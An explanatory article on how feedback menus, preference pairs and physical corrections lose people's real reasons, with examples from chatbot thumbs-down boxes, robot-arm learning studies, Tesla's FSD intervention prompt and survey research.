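# When the feedback channel has no place for a person's real reason for a correction

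## How a correction becomes a training signal, and where its reason can be lost

People can usually report an AI system's mistakes to its developers by pressing a thumbs-down, ticking a reason on a short list or choosing the better of two answers, and the developers may later train the system on these records. Suppose an employee with two part-time contracts asks her company's chatbot how many days of leave she has left. The chatbot politely gives the correct figure for one contract and names that contract, but she wanted it to ask which contract she meant before answering. She presses the thumbs-down, and a box opens for her to choose a reason. Oracle's documentation for its chatbot software shows a box of this kind, with the options Inaccurate, Inappropriate, Irrelevant and Other. The figure was accurate, the tone was fine and the subject was right. She clicks "Inaccurate" because it comes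 closest, so the correct figure is logged as inaccurate.

The box and the thumb are part of the chatbot's *feedback channel*, the set of inputs a person can use to tell a system that it did something wrong. A channel may also contain a comparison, a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) or a text box. A *correction* is any human act meant to change what the system does, now or in future. The employee's wish to be asked first is an *unlisted reason*, a real reason for a correction that no option in the channel expresses. Recording that wish as "Inaccurate" because the channel accepts nothing else is a *forced mapping*. Clicking "Other" would also have been a forced mapping, but a milder one, because it marks the answer as bad without giving a false reason.

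Many channels do accept free text. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user first clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" and can then select a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", or write a comment. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a design guide from Amazon Web Services, leaves the list of reasons to each developer, recommends an optional text field and warns against long follow-up questions. But people use the text field much less than the buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation* and found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29% had written a comment. The respondents were early adopters reporting their own habits, so the gap is more reliable than either figure alone. By May 2024, ChatGPT prompted users with categories where it had earlier opened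 a text box.

### From a click to a reward

The standard way to train on such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two responses to one prompt and a person picks the better one. The result is a *preference pair*: two responses, with a record of which one the person preferred. From many thousands of pairs, developers train a *reward model*, which predicts the *reward* a response deserves, the reward being the number that later training pushes the system to raise. The usual formula for fitting it is the Bradley–Terry model:

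P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If the rewards are equal, the chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model being trained writes responses to many prompts. It is called the *policy* because it is treated as a rule for choosing outputs. The reward model scores the responses, and each update makes the kinds that scored well more likely. No person needs to read these responses, so any mistake in the reward model passes directly into the policy. This is the risk of using what Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, calls a proxy objective. Some methods train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but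 they depend on the same records.

Developers use ratings and thumbs in the same training process. With scores from 1 to 5, they can train a model to predict the score, or pair a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and proceed as before. With thumbs, they can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

A preference pair has no place for a reason. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. It is harder to find out what companies do with the reasons users tick, and Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. In one public case, described by Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added further comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than GPT-3.5. The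 employee's click on "Inaccurate" would be an error in that kind of data.

### The person as a chooser

To say exactly what a learner gets wrong, one needs a model of how a person's reason produces a click. The common one comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, who treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

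The left side is the probability that the person picks option c, given her reward function r and the set C of options open to her. The reward function scores each possible behaviour of the system by how much she wants it. An option such as "Inaccurate" is not a behaviour, so the grounding function ψ translates it into one, such as the answers the chatbot would give if it checked its figures more carefully. The sum Σ over every option c′ in C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what she values most. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the option she values most. With two responses as the options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley–Terry again.

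The learner sees c and wants to know r, so it works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c, C) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

P(r) is the weight the learner gave to r before the click, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose β = 1 and the learner considers only two goals, correct figures and answers on the right subject, neither of which is the employee's real wish. If she wanted correct figures, "Inaccurate" would be worth 2 to her and each of the other three options 0. If she wanted the right subject, "Irrelevant" would be worth 2 and the rest 0. The probability of a click on "Inaccurate" is then e²/(e² + 3), about 71%, under the first goal and 1/(e² + 3), about 10%, under the second. If the learner starts from even odds, one click on "Inaccurate" raises its probability that she wants correct figures to 88%, and a second click raises it to 98%.

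Because experiments show that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, Jeon and colleagues also treat a punishment, such as a thumbs-down without a comment, as a comparison between what the system did and what the person expected it to do. The expected behaviour may not appear anywhere in the data. The employee expected the system to ask "Which contract?", but only she knows that.

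### Three places where the reason can get lost

The learner may be unable to represent the reason. Its *hypothesis space*, the set of goals it can use to explain human input, may leave out the right one. P(r) is then zero for that goal, and Bayes' rule keeps its probability at zero after every click. The weight goes to whichever remaining goal fits best. A robot arm can misinterpret a push in the same way.

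A wider hypothesis space does not help if the feedback options cannot express the reason, as when a driver must choose from a menu to explain why she took over from the car. We can add "ask me first" to the calculation above as a third goal, with equal starting weights for all three. No option serves that goal, so the learner assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four options for someone who holds it. After one click on "Inaccurate", correct figures get 67% of the weight and "ask me first" gets 24%. After two clicks, they get 88% and 11%. The learner can represent the employee's wish, but gives it less weight each time she picks the nearest label.

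The learner also needs to know what the options were. A log may keep the word "Inaccurate" and drop the menu it came from. A learner that assumes she could have complained about anything will infer that she considered "you should have asked me" and decided against it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also saw the cheaper packet infers that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. They tested such errors in small simulated grid worlds, where a learner inferred a simulated person's goals from the route that person picked. In most runs the error did no harm, since the learner ended up with an equally good plan. The harm was worst in a class of cases where only the learner believed the best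 route was available, and the person also had options the learner didn't know about. Losses there could be ten times the largest in neighbouring classes, and at the extreme the learner inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. When a person's reason isn't on the menu, a learner that assumes the menu was more complete than it was risks the same mistake.

This assumes that the person has a settled reason and would state it if she could, but she may not have put it into words yet. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 users of conversational agents about what they do when an exchange goes wrong. "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it," one said, and another lacked "the right adjectives". The sample was small and came mostly from technology companies and universities, but if anything those are people with practice at describing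 software faults. A text box still limits such users to the sentences that happen to come to mind. Where the person is still working out what she wants, the choice model itself is doubtful, because it takes r as fixed before the click.

More than one of these can be true at once. The chatbot's learner may have no way to represent asking first, the menu certainly has no option for it, and the employee may know only that the answer annoyed her. Adding "Should have asked me first" to the menu would then do little on its own, because she might not recognise her complaint in it, and the learner couldn't represent it even if she did.

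### Bits, and which distinctions survive

The information a menu leaves out can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A click on a four-option menu carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and only if people use all four options equally often. Telling sixteen equally likely reasons apart takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so at least 2 bits are lost. If each option covers four reasons, anyone who reads the log still has four possible reasons for every click. More is lost when some options cover more reasons than others. If three of the sixteen reasons have their own options and the other thirteen fall under "Other", a click carries just under 1 bit on average.

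More clicks cannot help the learner distinguish between two reasons that lead people to choose each option with the same probabilities. P(c | r, C) is the same for both reasons, so the learner's odds between them do not change, however many clicks it receives.

But the number of bits a menu carries is a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose the sixteen reasons combine four subjects (leave, pay, travel, equipment) with four repairs (correct the fact, ask first, shorten the answer, change the tone). A menu of subjects and a menu of repairs each carry 2 bits. Developers learn from the subject menu where complaints arise but not what to change, whereas they learn from the repair menu that the employee wanted the assistant to ask first. The question "Was the information wrong?" carries only about 0.8 bits here, but it would do more than the subject menu to keep correct figures from being marked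 as false.

Measurements on real annotations support this. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, includes an analysis of a dataset in which annotators compared two responses, scored the difference and explained their judgments in writing. Each annotator's choice alone provided most of the information for predicting which response the majority preferred, and scores and comments added little. This was nearly guaranteed, because the majority preference is itself a choice between the two responses. For predicting how strongly an annotator felt, the comments added about 0.9 bits beyond the choice, while shuffled comments added none. Developers often discard such detail after collecting it. Lambert describes early work in which people graded their preference on an eight-point scale, which can carry up to 3 bits, and the developers reduced each grade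 to one bit before training the reward model.

### What people do when no option fits

Most users give no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, through about 36,000 turns of conversation, and they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of them. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users rated fewer than 2% of the tools' reports this way. Users don't always stay silent because their reason is unlisted. Many have no complaint, and the users Sharma and colleagues interviewed often rephrased the request, started a new chat or did the job themselves.

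Silence biases the data as well as shrinking it, because users withhold feedback more often on some kinds of answer than on others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models already in public use, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and react once they have a concrete answer. Reward models trained on those thumbs came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. A chatbot trained on such a signal would become less likely to ask the employee which contract she meant. A learning system can make the problem worse by treating silence as a choice. Jeon and colleagues, for example, interpret a person's decision not to switch off a robot as a preference for letting it continue. That inference is reasonable when the person has a hand on the switch, but much less so when someone has closed a feedback box because nothing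 in it applied.

Others pick the nearest option, which can distort the results. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who answered in their own words, 43% named something outside the five issues listed in the other version of the question. Among those who heard the list, only 8% did, although they were free to. The share naming the economy was 35% without the list and 58% with it. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes an older experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that asked what people most wanted in a job, and nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the closed list. Some of the gap may reflect people's real views, because a list can remind them of things they care about. But the 8% suggests that an "Other" option can miss much of what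 a menu omits. In training data, nearest picks consistently inflate one label, so a larger sample only increases the model's confidence in the wrong reason.

Picking at random is less harmful. If a hundred people with an unlisted reason click at random on a four-option menu, each option gains about 25 clicks. The real differences between options become harder to see, but no false reason gains more than the others. People seldom click that evenly, though. Pew Research Center notes that respondents who read a list themselves tend to choose items near the top, and it shuffles many of its lists to spread this bias across the options. In a feedback box with a fixed order, careless clicks would go mostly to the first option, which in Oracle's list is "Inaccurate".

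## A robot arm that learns the wrong lesson from a push

Someone who corrects a robot arm by pushing it can push in any direction and as hard as she likes, but the robot can still draw the wrong conclusion if its hypothesis space leaves out her goal. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an arm that moves too close to a woman at a table, so she pushes it away from her body. The robot measures its distance to the table but not to people. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot wrongly infers that she wants it closer to the table. It stays low for the rest of the task, and nothing in its goals keeps it away from her.

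### The ordinary update

The robot describes each path by its *features*, numbers that measure things a person might care about, such as the arm's height above the table or the tilt of a cup. It totals each feature over all the points on the path, multiplies each total by a weight, and adds the results to get the path's cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Then it follows the path with the lowest cost. Designers choose the features in advance, and the robot learns only the weights, so its hypothesis space is every possible weighting of those features.

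When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one she would prefer. It compares the two paths and adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The number α (alpha) sets how much one push changes the weights. Suppose the weight on height is 0.2, α is 0.1, and the push lowers the total height along the path by 3 units. The new weight is 0.2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The robot's penalty for height is now 2.5 times as large, so it plans a lower path.

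The woman's push changed both the arm's height and its distance from her body, but the robot has a weight only for height. The formula leaves the weights unchanged only if a push changes none of the known features, and it is hard to move a jointed arm without changing any of them. Tracking uncertainty does not solve the problem either, because a robot that assigns a probability to every set of weights still assigns none to the possibility that all of them are wrong.

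### Measuring wasted effort

Bobu and colleagues' remedy relies on people not pushing harder than they need to. Someone who wants the arm lower will press straight down. The woman pushed mostly sideways, which is a wasteful way to lower an arm, so she probably wanted something else.

To make this comparison, the robot first records the push as a list u of k numbers, one for the turning force on each joint, and works out how the push changes the features. The sum of the squares of these numbers, |u|², measures the person's effort. Next, the robot searches for u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then calculates

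β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

β is the choice model's measure of reliability. Learners usually treat it as fixed, but here the robot estimates it afresh from each push. The estimate assumes that a push becomes exponentially less likely as it wastes more effort. If D is the wasted effort, |u|² − |u*|², then the logarithm of the push's probability is (k/2) log β − βD, plus a constant. This is highest where its derivative with respect to β, k/(2β) − D, is zero, which gives β = k/(2D).

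The arm in the experiments had seven joints, so k = 7. If a push has a squared effort of 25 and the gentlest alternative has one of 4, then β = 7/(2 × 21), or about 0.17. If the push has a squared effort of 5 and the alternative is unchanged, then β = 7/(2 × 1) = 3.5. The known features account for nearly all the effort of the second push but very little of the first.

The robot still has to judge when β is low enough to suggest that a correction is irrelevant. The researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, then fitted one curve to the β values of *relevant* corrections (those aimed at a feature the robot knew) and another to those of irrelevant ones. The robot starts from even odds and uses the two curves and Bayes' rule to turn β into a probability that the correction is relevant. If a β of 0.17 were nine times as common among irrelevant pushes as among relevant ones, that probability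 would be 10%.

Finally, the robot scales the ordinary update by a factor w between 0 and 1:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The factor w depends on the probability of relevance and on how well the change in features fits each explanation. It is 1 if the robot is certain that the push is relevant, which gives the ordinary update, and 0 if the robot is certain that the push is irrelevant, which leaves the weights unchanged. With a w of 0.1, the weight on height in the example would rise from 0.2 to 0.23 instead of 0.5. In principle, the robot could estimate β and the weights together, which would discount strange pushes automatically, but that calculation is too slow for an arm in motion.

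### Two experiments with real pushes

Bobu and colleagues tested whether β separates the two kinds of push by asking 12 people to push a robot arm as it carried a cup. Each person tried to correct one thing (the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup) with a single push. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. The researchers later used the recordings to calculate β for robots whose models included different subsets of the features, so the same push could be relevant for one robot and irrelevant for another.

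Irrelevant pushes had β values close to 0, and relevant ones had higher values, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0017). The relevant values also varied widely because some people corrected the arm more efficiently than others, so a clumsy push may look irrelevant even if the robot knows the feature. The recordings also confirmed the fault in the ordinary update, since pushes aimed at an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably.

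In the second experiment, the arm learned while people pushed it. The 12 participants, none of whom had used this robot before, tried the ordinary and the scaled update on both relevant and irrelevant corrections. The arm carried the cup too high in two of the four tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first watched the faulty path and the path they had to teach. In the tasks with a missing feature, the researchers also told them to correct any other unwanted changes the robot made.

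The main measure was regret, the gap between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the arm took. For irrelevant corrections, the scaled update led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). For relevant corrections, the two updates did equally well (p = 0.9991), so scaling the update did not stop the robot from learning from them.

In a survey with a seven-point scale, participants also rated the scaled update better on unintended learning, measured with statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot" (p = 0.0046). Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two updates on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This is to be expected, because neither update can teach the robot a feature it lacks.

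The study was small, and the researchers told each participant what to correct, so everyone had one clear reason in mind. Someone who is unsure what bothers her may push less efficiently, and the robot would then discount her push whether or not its model included the feature.

The scaled update also only limits the damage. The robot no longer sinks towards the tabletop, but it comes just as close to the woman at the table on the next run, and she has to push it away again. Discounting her push, like clicking "Other" in the chatbot's feedback box, avoids recording a false reason but doesn't record the true one.

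### When the wrong goal fits

People can also teach a robot by guiding its arm through a whole task. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to such demonstrations. The robot compares the person's path with 1,500 other paths for the same task. It calculates how likely the person would be to choose the demonstrated path under each of 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β. If one combination explains the path well, most of the probability goes to that combination with a high β. If none does, the probability spreads across all of them at the lowest values of β.

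The researchers tested this with demonstrations from 12 people. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every goal.

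But the method failed when the researchers changed where the person stood. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now avoided the laptop too, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a path that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low after these demonstrations. Pooling all 12 demonstrations reduced its confidence, but the laptop remained the most probable explanation. The effort test for pushes has the same weakness. If the woman had leaned over the arm and pressed it straight down, away from her, her push would have looked like an efficient request for a lower path.

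The robot also made the opposite error, assigning low confidence to a goal that it could represent. Its table feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path by that measure dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural, and a single demonstration of this kind left the robot unsure of the goal. With all 12 demonstrations, it found the right one. Low confidence can therefore mean either that a feature is missing or that the robot has a poor model of how people pursue a goal it already knows.

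A longer list of features makes a missing goal harder to detect, because one of the known goals is more likely to fit any single input. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, and expect a robot with a long list to need many varied demonstrations before it can rule out every wrong goal. Reward models for chatbots can represent far more goals than three weighted features can, so a single odd judgement is unlikely to stand out as unexplained.

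### Teaching the missing feature

A robot can also ask for help when it cannot explain a push. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) does this when β falls below a threshold. It asks the person for *feature traces*, short movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. The woman at the table would place the arm right beside her body and draw it away until she felt comfortable, then repeat this from other directions and heights.

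A small neural network learns the new feature from these traces. It assigns each position of the arm a value between 0 and 1, and is trained to make the values fall steadily along each trace. Training treats every pair of positions on a trace as a comparison, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that is used to fit reward models to people's choices. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so a little human effort yields a lot of data. Further comparisons push all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another.

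The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it could not explain. This time it changes only the weight of the new feature, so it applies the woman's original correction to the goal she had in mind.

With an expert teacher and a real arm, ten traces were enough to learn most of the six features tested. The hardest, which penalised passing between two objects, was learned only roughly. In three tasks, feature traces also led to a more accurate reward than a method that learns the whole reward from full demonstrations, even though that method received more data.

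Twelve non-experts then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features had somewhat larger errors than the expert's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Rewards built on these features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But most participants had a technical background, and the researchers told everyone which features to teach, so nobody had to work out what had bothered them and then find a way to demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer 2022 paper on the method, also applies traces to learning from demonstrations. There, a person teaches the features one at a time before teaching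 the robot how to combine them.

Traces can be ambiguous too, since moving an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a nearby cup. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting people move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the arm's path stays the same, only the moved object can explain why the motion became acceptable. Moving objects also lets people show where two objects on the table should stand relative to each other, which they cannot express by moving the arm.

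In a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered from arm movements. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two others marked too wide an area. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would think of moving the laptop.

### Saying what the push was about

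A person can also explain a push in words. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines physical corrections with speech. When a driver turns the wheel and says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model estimates which known features she means and how much to change their weights, with a confidence level. The more specific her words, the more they count relative to the movement of the wheel.

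Fifteen non-experts tested the system in a driving simulator. The system learned the intended behaviour with significantly less error than a version that used only their steering (p = 0.040) or one updated only from language (p = 0.015). Participants also found it more understandable than the steering-only version, though not significantly easier to use. But speech helps only with features that the designers have already listed. If the woman at the table said "you're too close to me", the language model could at best mark every known feature as irrelevant. That would leave the features' weights almost unchanged, so the robot would avoid learning a false lesson but still wouldn't learn to keep its distance from her.

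In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot ask a person about features that vary widely between her demonstrations. The variation may mean that she doesn't care about a feature, or that she was concentrating on something else. The robot says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

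In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations after hearing such an explanation, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or without any guidance. The explanation always named the right feature. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after explanations, but got worse by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance. The explanations helped largely because the robot assumed that people had concentrated on the feature it named, and gave that feature more weight when interpreting their demonstrations. Without this assumption, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017.

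The robot in that study can ask only about features it already has, so it could not ask the woman whether it was standing too close. The same is true of the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the features it is unsure of to choose which comparisons to show a person.

A robot that can write its own features could respond to her complaint. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model takes a spoken correction and checks whether the existing features capture it. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature that is too narrow and remove those that no longer matter. The spoken correction determines which features the robot considers, and demonstrations then set each feature's weight.

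In simple simulated navigation tasks, a rival method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when the robot had the right feature in too narrow a form. Being able to broaden features is therefore useful, but the language model then has to guess how far a person's reason extends. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model may extend the feature to all electronics, so the robot also steers around a calculator that the person never mentioned.

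## Tesla drivers who must give a reason for taking over

A Tesla driver can physically correct her car, as the woman at the table corrected the robot arm, but since April 2026 Tesla has also asked for a reason and kept asking until she responds. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and parks while the driver watches the road. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, says drivers can take over at any time by braking, turning the steering wheel or pressing a button on it. A short menu of reasons then appears on the touchscreen.

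Tesla had collected spoken comments since 2023, but drivers could ignore the request, which disappeared after a few seconds. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that the new prompt had no dismiss button and stayed on the screen, even in a parked car, until the driver tapped an option or recorded a voice note.

### How the menu changed

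The first version came with FSD 14.3.2 in late April and had four options: Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. It filled the middle of the screen and blocked the controls for navigation, climate and drive selection.

By 28 April, Tesla had replaced "Other" with "Navigation". Drivers had complained for years about wrong speed limits, poor routes and trips that ended at the back of a building. The first menu had grouped these problems under "Other", according to Teslarati's *Tesla begins probing owners on FSD’s navigation errors* (2026).

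A third version followed within days. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) describes a smaller panel, lower on the screen, with the question "Why did you intervene?" and the options Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical. Drivers still couldn't swipe the panel away, but they could use the other controls and answer later.

FSD 14.3.3 arrived in mid-May. In *Massive UI bug and workaround*, a thread on a Cybertruck owners' forum, an owner replied to cybergriz that this version had an option for parking.

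Drivers also found that double-tapping the microphone button recorded an empty voice note and dismissed the prompt. Malik reports in *Tesla Closes Loophole That Let Drivers Skip FSD Disengagement Feedback* that Tesla has since closed a loophole of this kind, which involved double-tapping the scroll wheel. It isn't clear whether the two accounts describe the same trick, so the empty voice note may still work.

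### What drivers tapped

The voice note lets a driver give her real reason. She can press a button and say that the car was heading for a puddle. One owner in the forum thread recommends this and notes that it takes a second. The menu forces a driver's reason into one of its categories only if she won't or can't speak, or if someone at Tesla counts the taps and ignores the recordings.

Some drivers tap labels that don't fit. Electrek heard from several who found no option for their reason and picked one at random to clear the screen. In cybergriz's thread, one owner says he usually takes over for convenience, such as to pull into his garage, and doesn't consider this a fault in the software, but he still hits "Critical" or double-taps the microphone. Another hits "Critical" to express his dislike of the menu, though he thinks he used to report problems well by voice. Cybergriz often doesn't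 notice the prompt until it gets in his way, and says "by then I forget why I disengaged".

Better categories would help none of these three drivers, for different reasons. The garage owner has no complaint, so every option is false, including "Other" if Tesla brought it back. The protester knows his reason and withholds it. The forgetful driver had a reason that may well have been on the list, and would have given it if the prompt had come sooner.

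The accounts come from a few people annoyed enough to post, so they show that false tags occur but not how common they are.

Even a careful driver can struggle with the categories, because they overlap. On 23 April, before "Navigation" existed, a Teslarati tester took over when FSD chose an illegal manoeuvre. He tagged it "Critical" rather than "Other", reasoning that it went beyond preference and that a police officer would have written a ticket. With the later menu, he could also have justified choosing "Navigation", which identifies the part of the system that failed, while "Critical" describes how serious the failure was. Two drivers who agreed completely about the same mistake could therefore file it under different labels, and someone comparing the counts would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about the driving.

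### What "Other" was for

The switch to "Navigation" gave one large group of drivers a label for their reason, but it removed the only label that everyone else with an unlisted reason could honestly choose. A driver who takes over because a sick passenger wants to stop at once can stretch "Discomfort" to cover that. One who takes over to let a neighbour's child fetch a ball, or because she enjoys the next stretch of road, has to choose "Preference" or use the microphone.

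The share of drivers who chose "Other" was also a rough measure of how much the menu left out, and a sudden rise would suggest that something new was going wrong. Without that option, reasons that don't fit are counted under the named categories, and the menu looks complete. If the forum report about parking is right, Tesla added another missing reason within about three weeks, but until then there was no "Other" category in which to count it.

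Tesla could have kept "Other" and added "Navigation" as a fifth option. This would have raised the menu's 2-bit limit a little and given drivers slightly more to read.

### How a rare label fills with false reports

Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times. In 100 cases the danger is real and "Critical" is the correct tag, in 500 the reason is one of the other three on the menu, and in 400 the reason is not listed. If drivers tag the first 600 correctly and spread the other 400 evenly over the four options, each option gains 100 false tags. "Critical" then has 200 tags, half of them false.

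How much false answers distort a label depends on how often that label is the true reason. If 300 of the 1,000 takeovers really were matters of preference, drivers would select "Preference" 400 times, and only a quarter of those answers would be false. The same 100 false answers would most distort the rarest label, which on this menu is also the most important for safety.

Drivers might not spread the 400 taps evenly across the labels. If half went to "Critical", as they might if many drivers behaved like the two on the forum, 300 takeovers would carry that label and two thirds of them would be false. If all 400 went to "Preference" as the nearest fit, none of the takeovers labeled "Critical" would be false.

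Real critical takeovers are probably much rarer than one in ten. Electrek's *Tesla teases new FSD features* (2026) cites crowdsourced data that put them at about one in every 3,000 miles. At that rate, a driver who makes 10-mile trips and always parks the car herself would take over to park about 300 times for each critical takeover. If she tapped "Critical" one in a hundred of those times to clear the screen, she would file about three false reports for every true one.

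The effect of a false tag depends on how the tag is used. If engineers use the tags to choose which video clips to watch, half of the clips in the first example waste their time, but the mistake does no further harm. If the tags train a reward model directly, the model learns that an ordinary approach to a garage resembles a near miss, and the policy may start to brake or hesitate near garages.

### What Tesla has not published

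Tesla has not published how it uses the tags or how often they are wrong. Teslarati and Electrek both write that the tags go into training, which is plausible, but neither cites a Tesla document. In the release notes for FSD 14.3.3, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), Tesla asks drivers to help improve the software by selecting a reason after taking over, without further explanation. In the same notes, Tesla credits several improvements to reinforcement learning on hard examples from customers' cars, but does not say whether the tags helped to find them.

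Tesla could estimate the error rate for "Critical" fairly easily by having reviewers watch a random sample of the clips with that tag and count those that show no danger. Reviewers could also check the driver's movements, since a hard swerve at 60 miles an hour and a light touch on the brake in a car park probably have different reasons. These checks would work much less well for "Preference", because a driver can take over out of preference when nothing in the video looks wrong.

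In June, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason people now intervene" and that critical safety interventions were extremely rare. Electrek pointed out that he gave no data. Basenor's *FSD Intervention Data* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories, says the claim about parking is based on drivers' answers from the menu. Musk's post doesn't mention the menu, though, and Tesla could also use the cars' locations to count takeovers near a destination.

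If he did rely on the menu, random taps are no reason to doubt the second half of his claim, because they make critical takeovers look more common than they are. A more worrying error is a missed critical takeover, which happens when a driver who has just avoided a crash clears the prompt with an empty voice note and leaves no "Critical" tag.

The "Parking" tag also shows that a correct tag may explain little. Musk promised that FSD would soon remember where each driver likes to park. A Teslarati reporter often takes over as soon as he enters a car park, because he wants a space far from the entrance and from other people's car doors. The tag leaves out both preferences. A car that memorised his usual space at the office would satisfy him there, but that memory would not help it avoid the entrance and other cars at a new supermarket.

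### Survey questions with the right answers missing

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987) tested a deliberately poor list of answer options. They asked about 350 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. A random half answered in their own words, and fewer than 3% of them named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. The other half heard those four problems as options and were invited to name a different one if they preferred, but 60% chose one of the four. In this group 32% chose public schools, compared with about 1% in the first.

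The invitation worked as an "Other" option, and about 39% of the people who heard the list used it. That figure roughly indicates what Tesla might gain by restoring "Other". If 40% of the 400 drivers with unlisted reasons chose it, 240 would still tap a listed reason. If those 240 were spread evenly across the listed reasons, they would add 60 false tags to "Critical", which would then show 160 takeovers, 37.5% of them false, down from 50%. The comparison is loose, because a person answering an interviewer doesn't have to clear a prompt from a screen. But this result and the post-election poll both suggest that "Other" would reduce the number of false tags, not eliminate them.

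Schuman's earlier experiments with Stanley Presser, including the one about what people want in a job, had led him to recommend that researchers ask an open question first and build the list of options from the answers. Tesla was well placed to do this because it had about three years of voice notes that drivers had chosen to record. Its first menu still left out "Navigation", although the complaints that led to that option were just as old.

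### Doctors who override drug alerts

Survey experiments can't show whether a particular answer was false, because researchers can't check what a respondent really thinks. Prescribing software is a closer parallel to the takeover prompt. It shows an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly. The doctor can override the alert, but many systems then require a reason, which researchers can compare with the patient's records.

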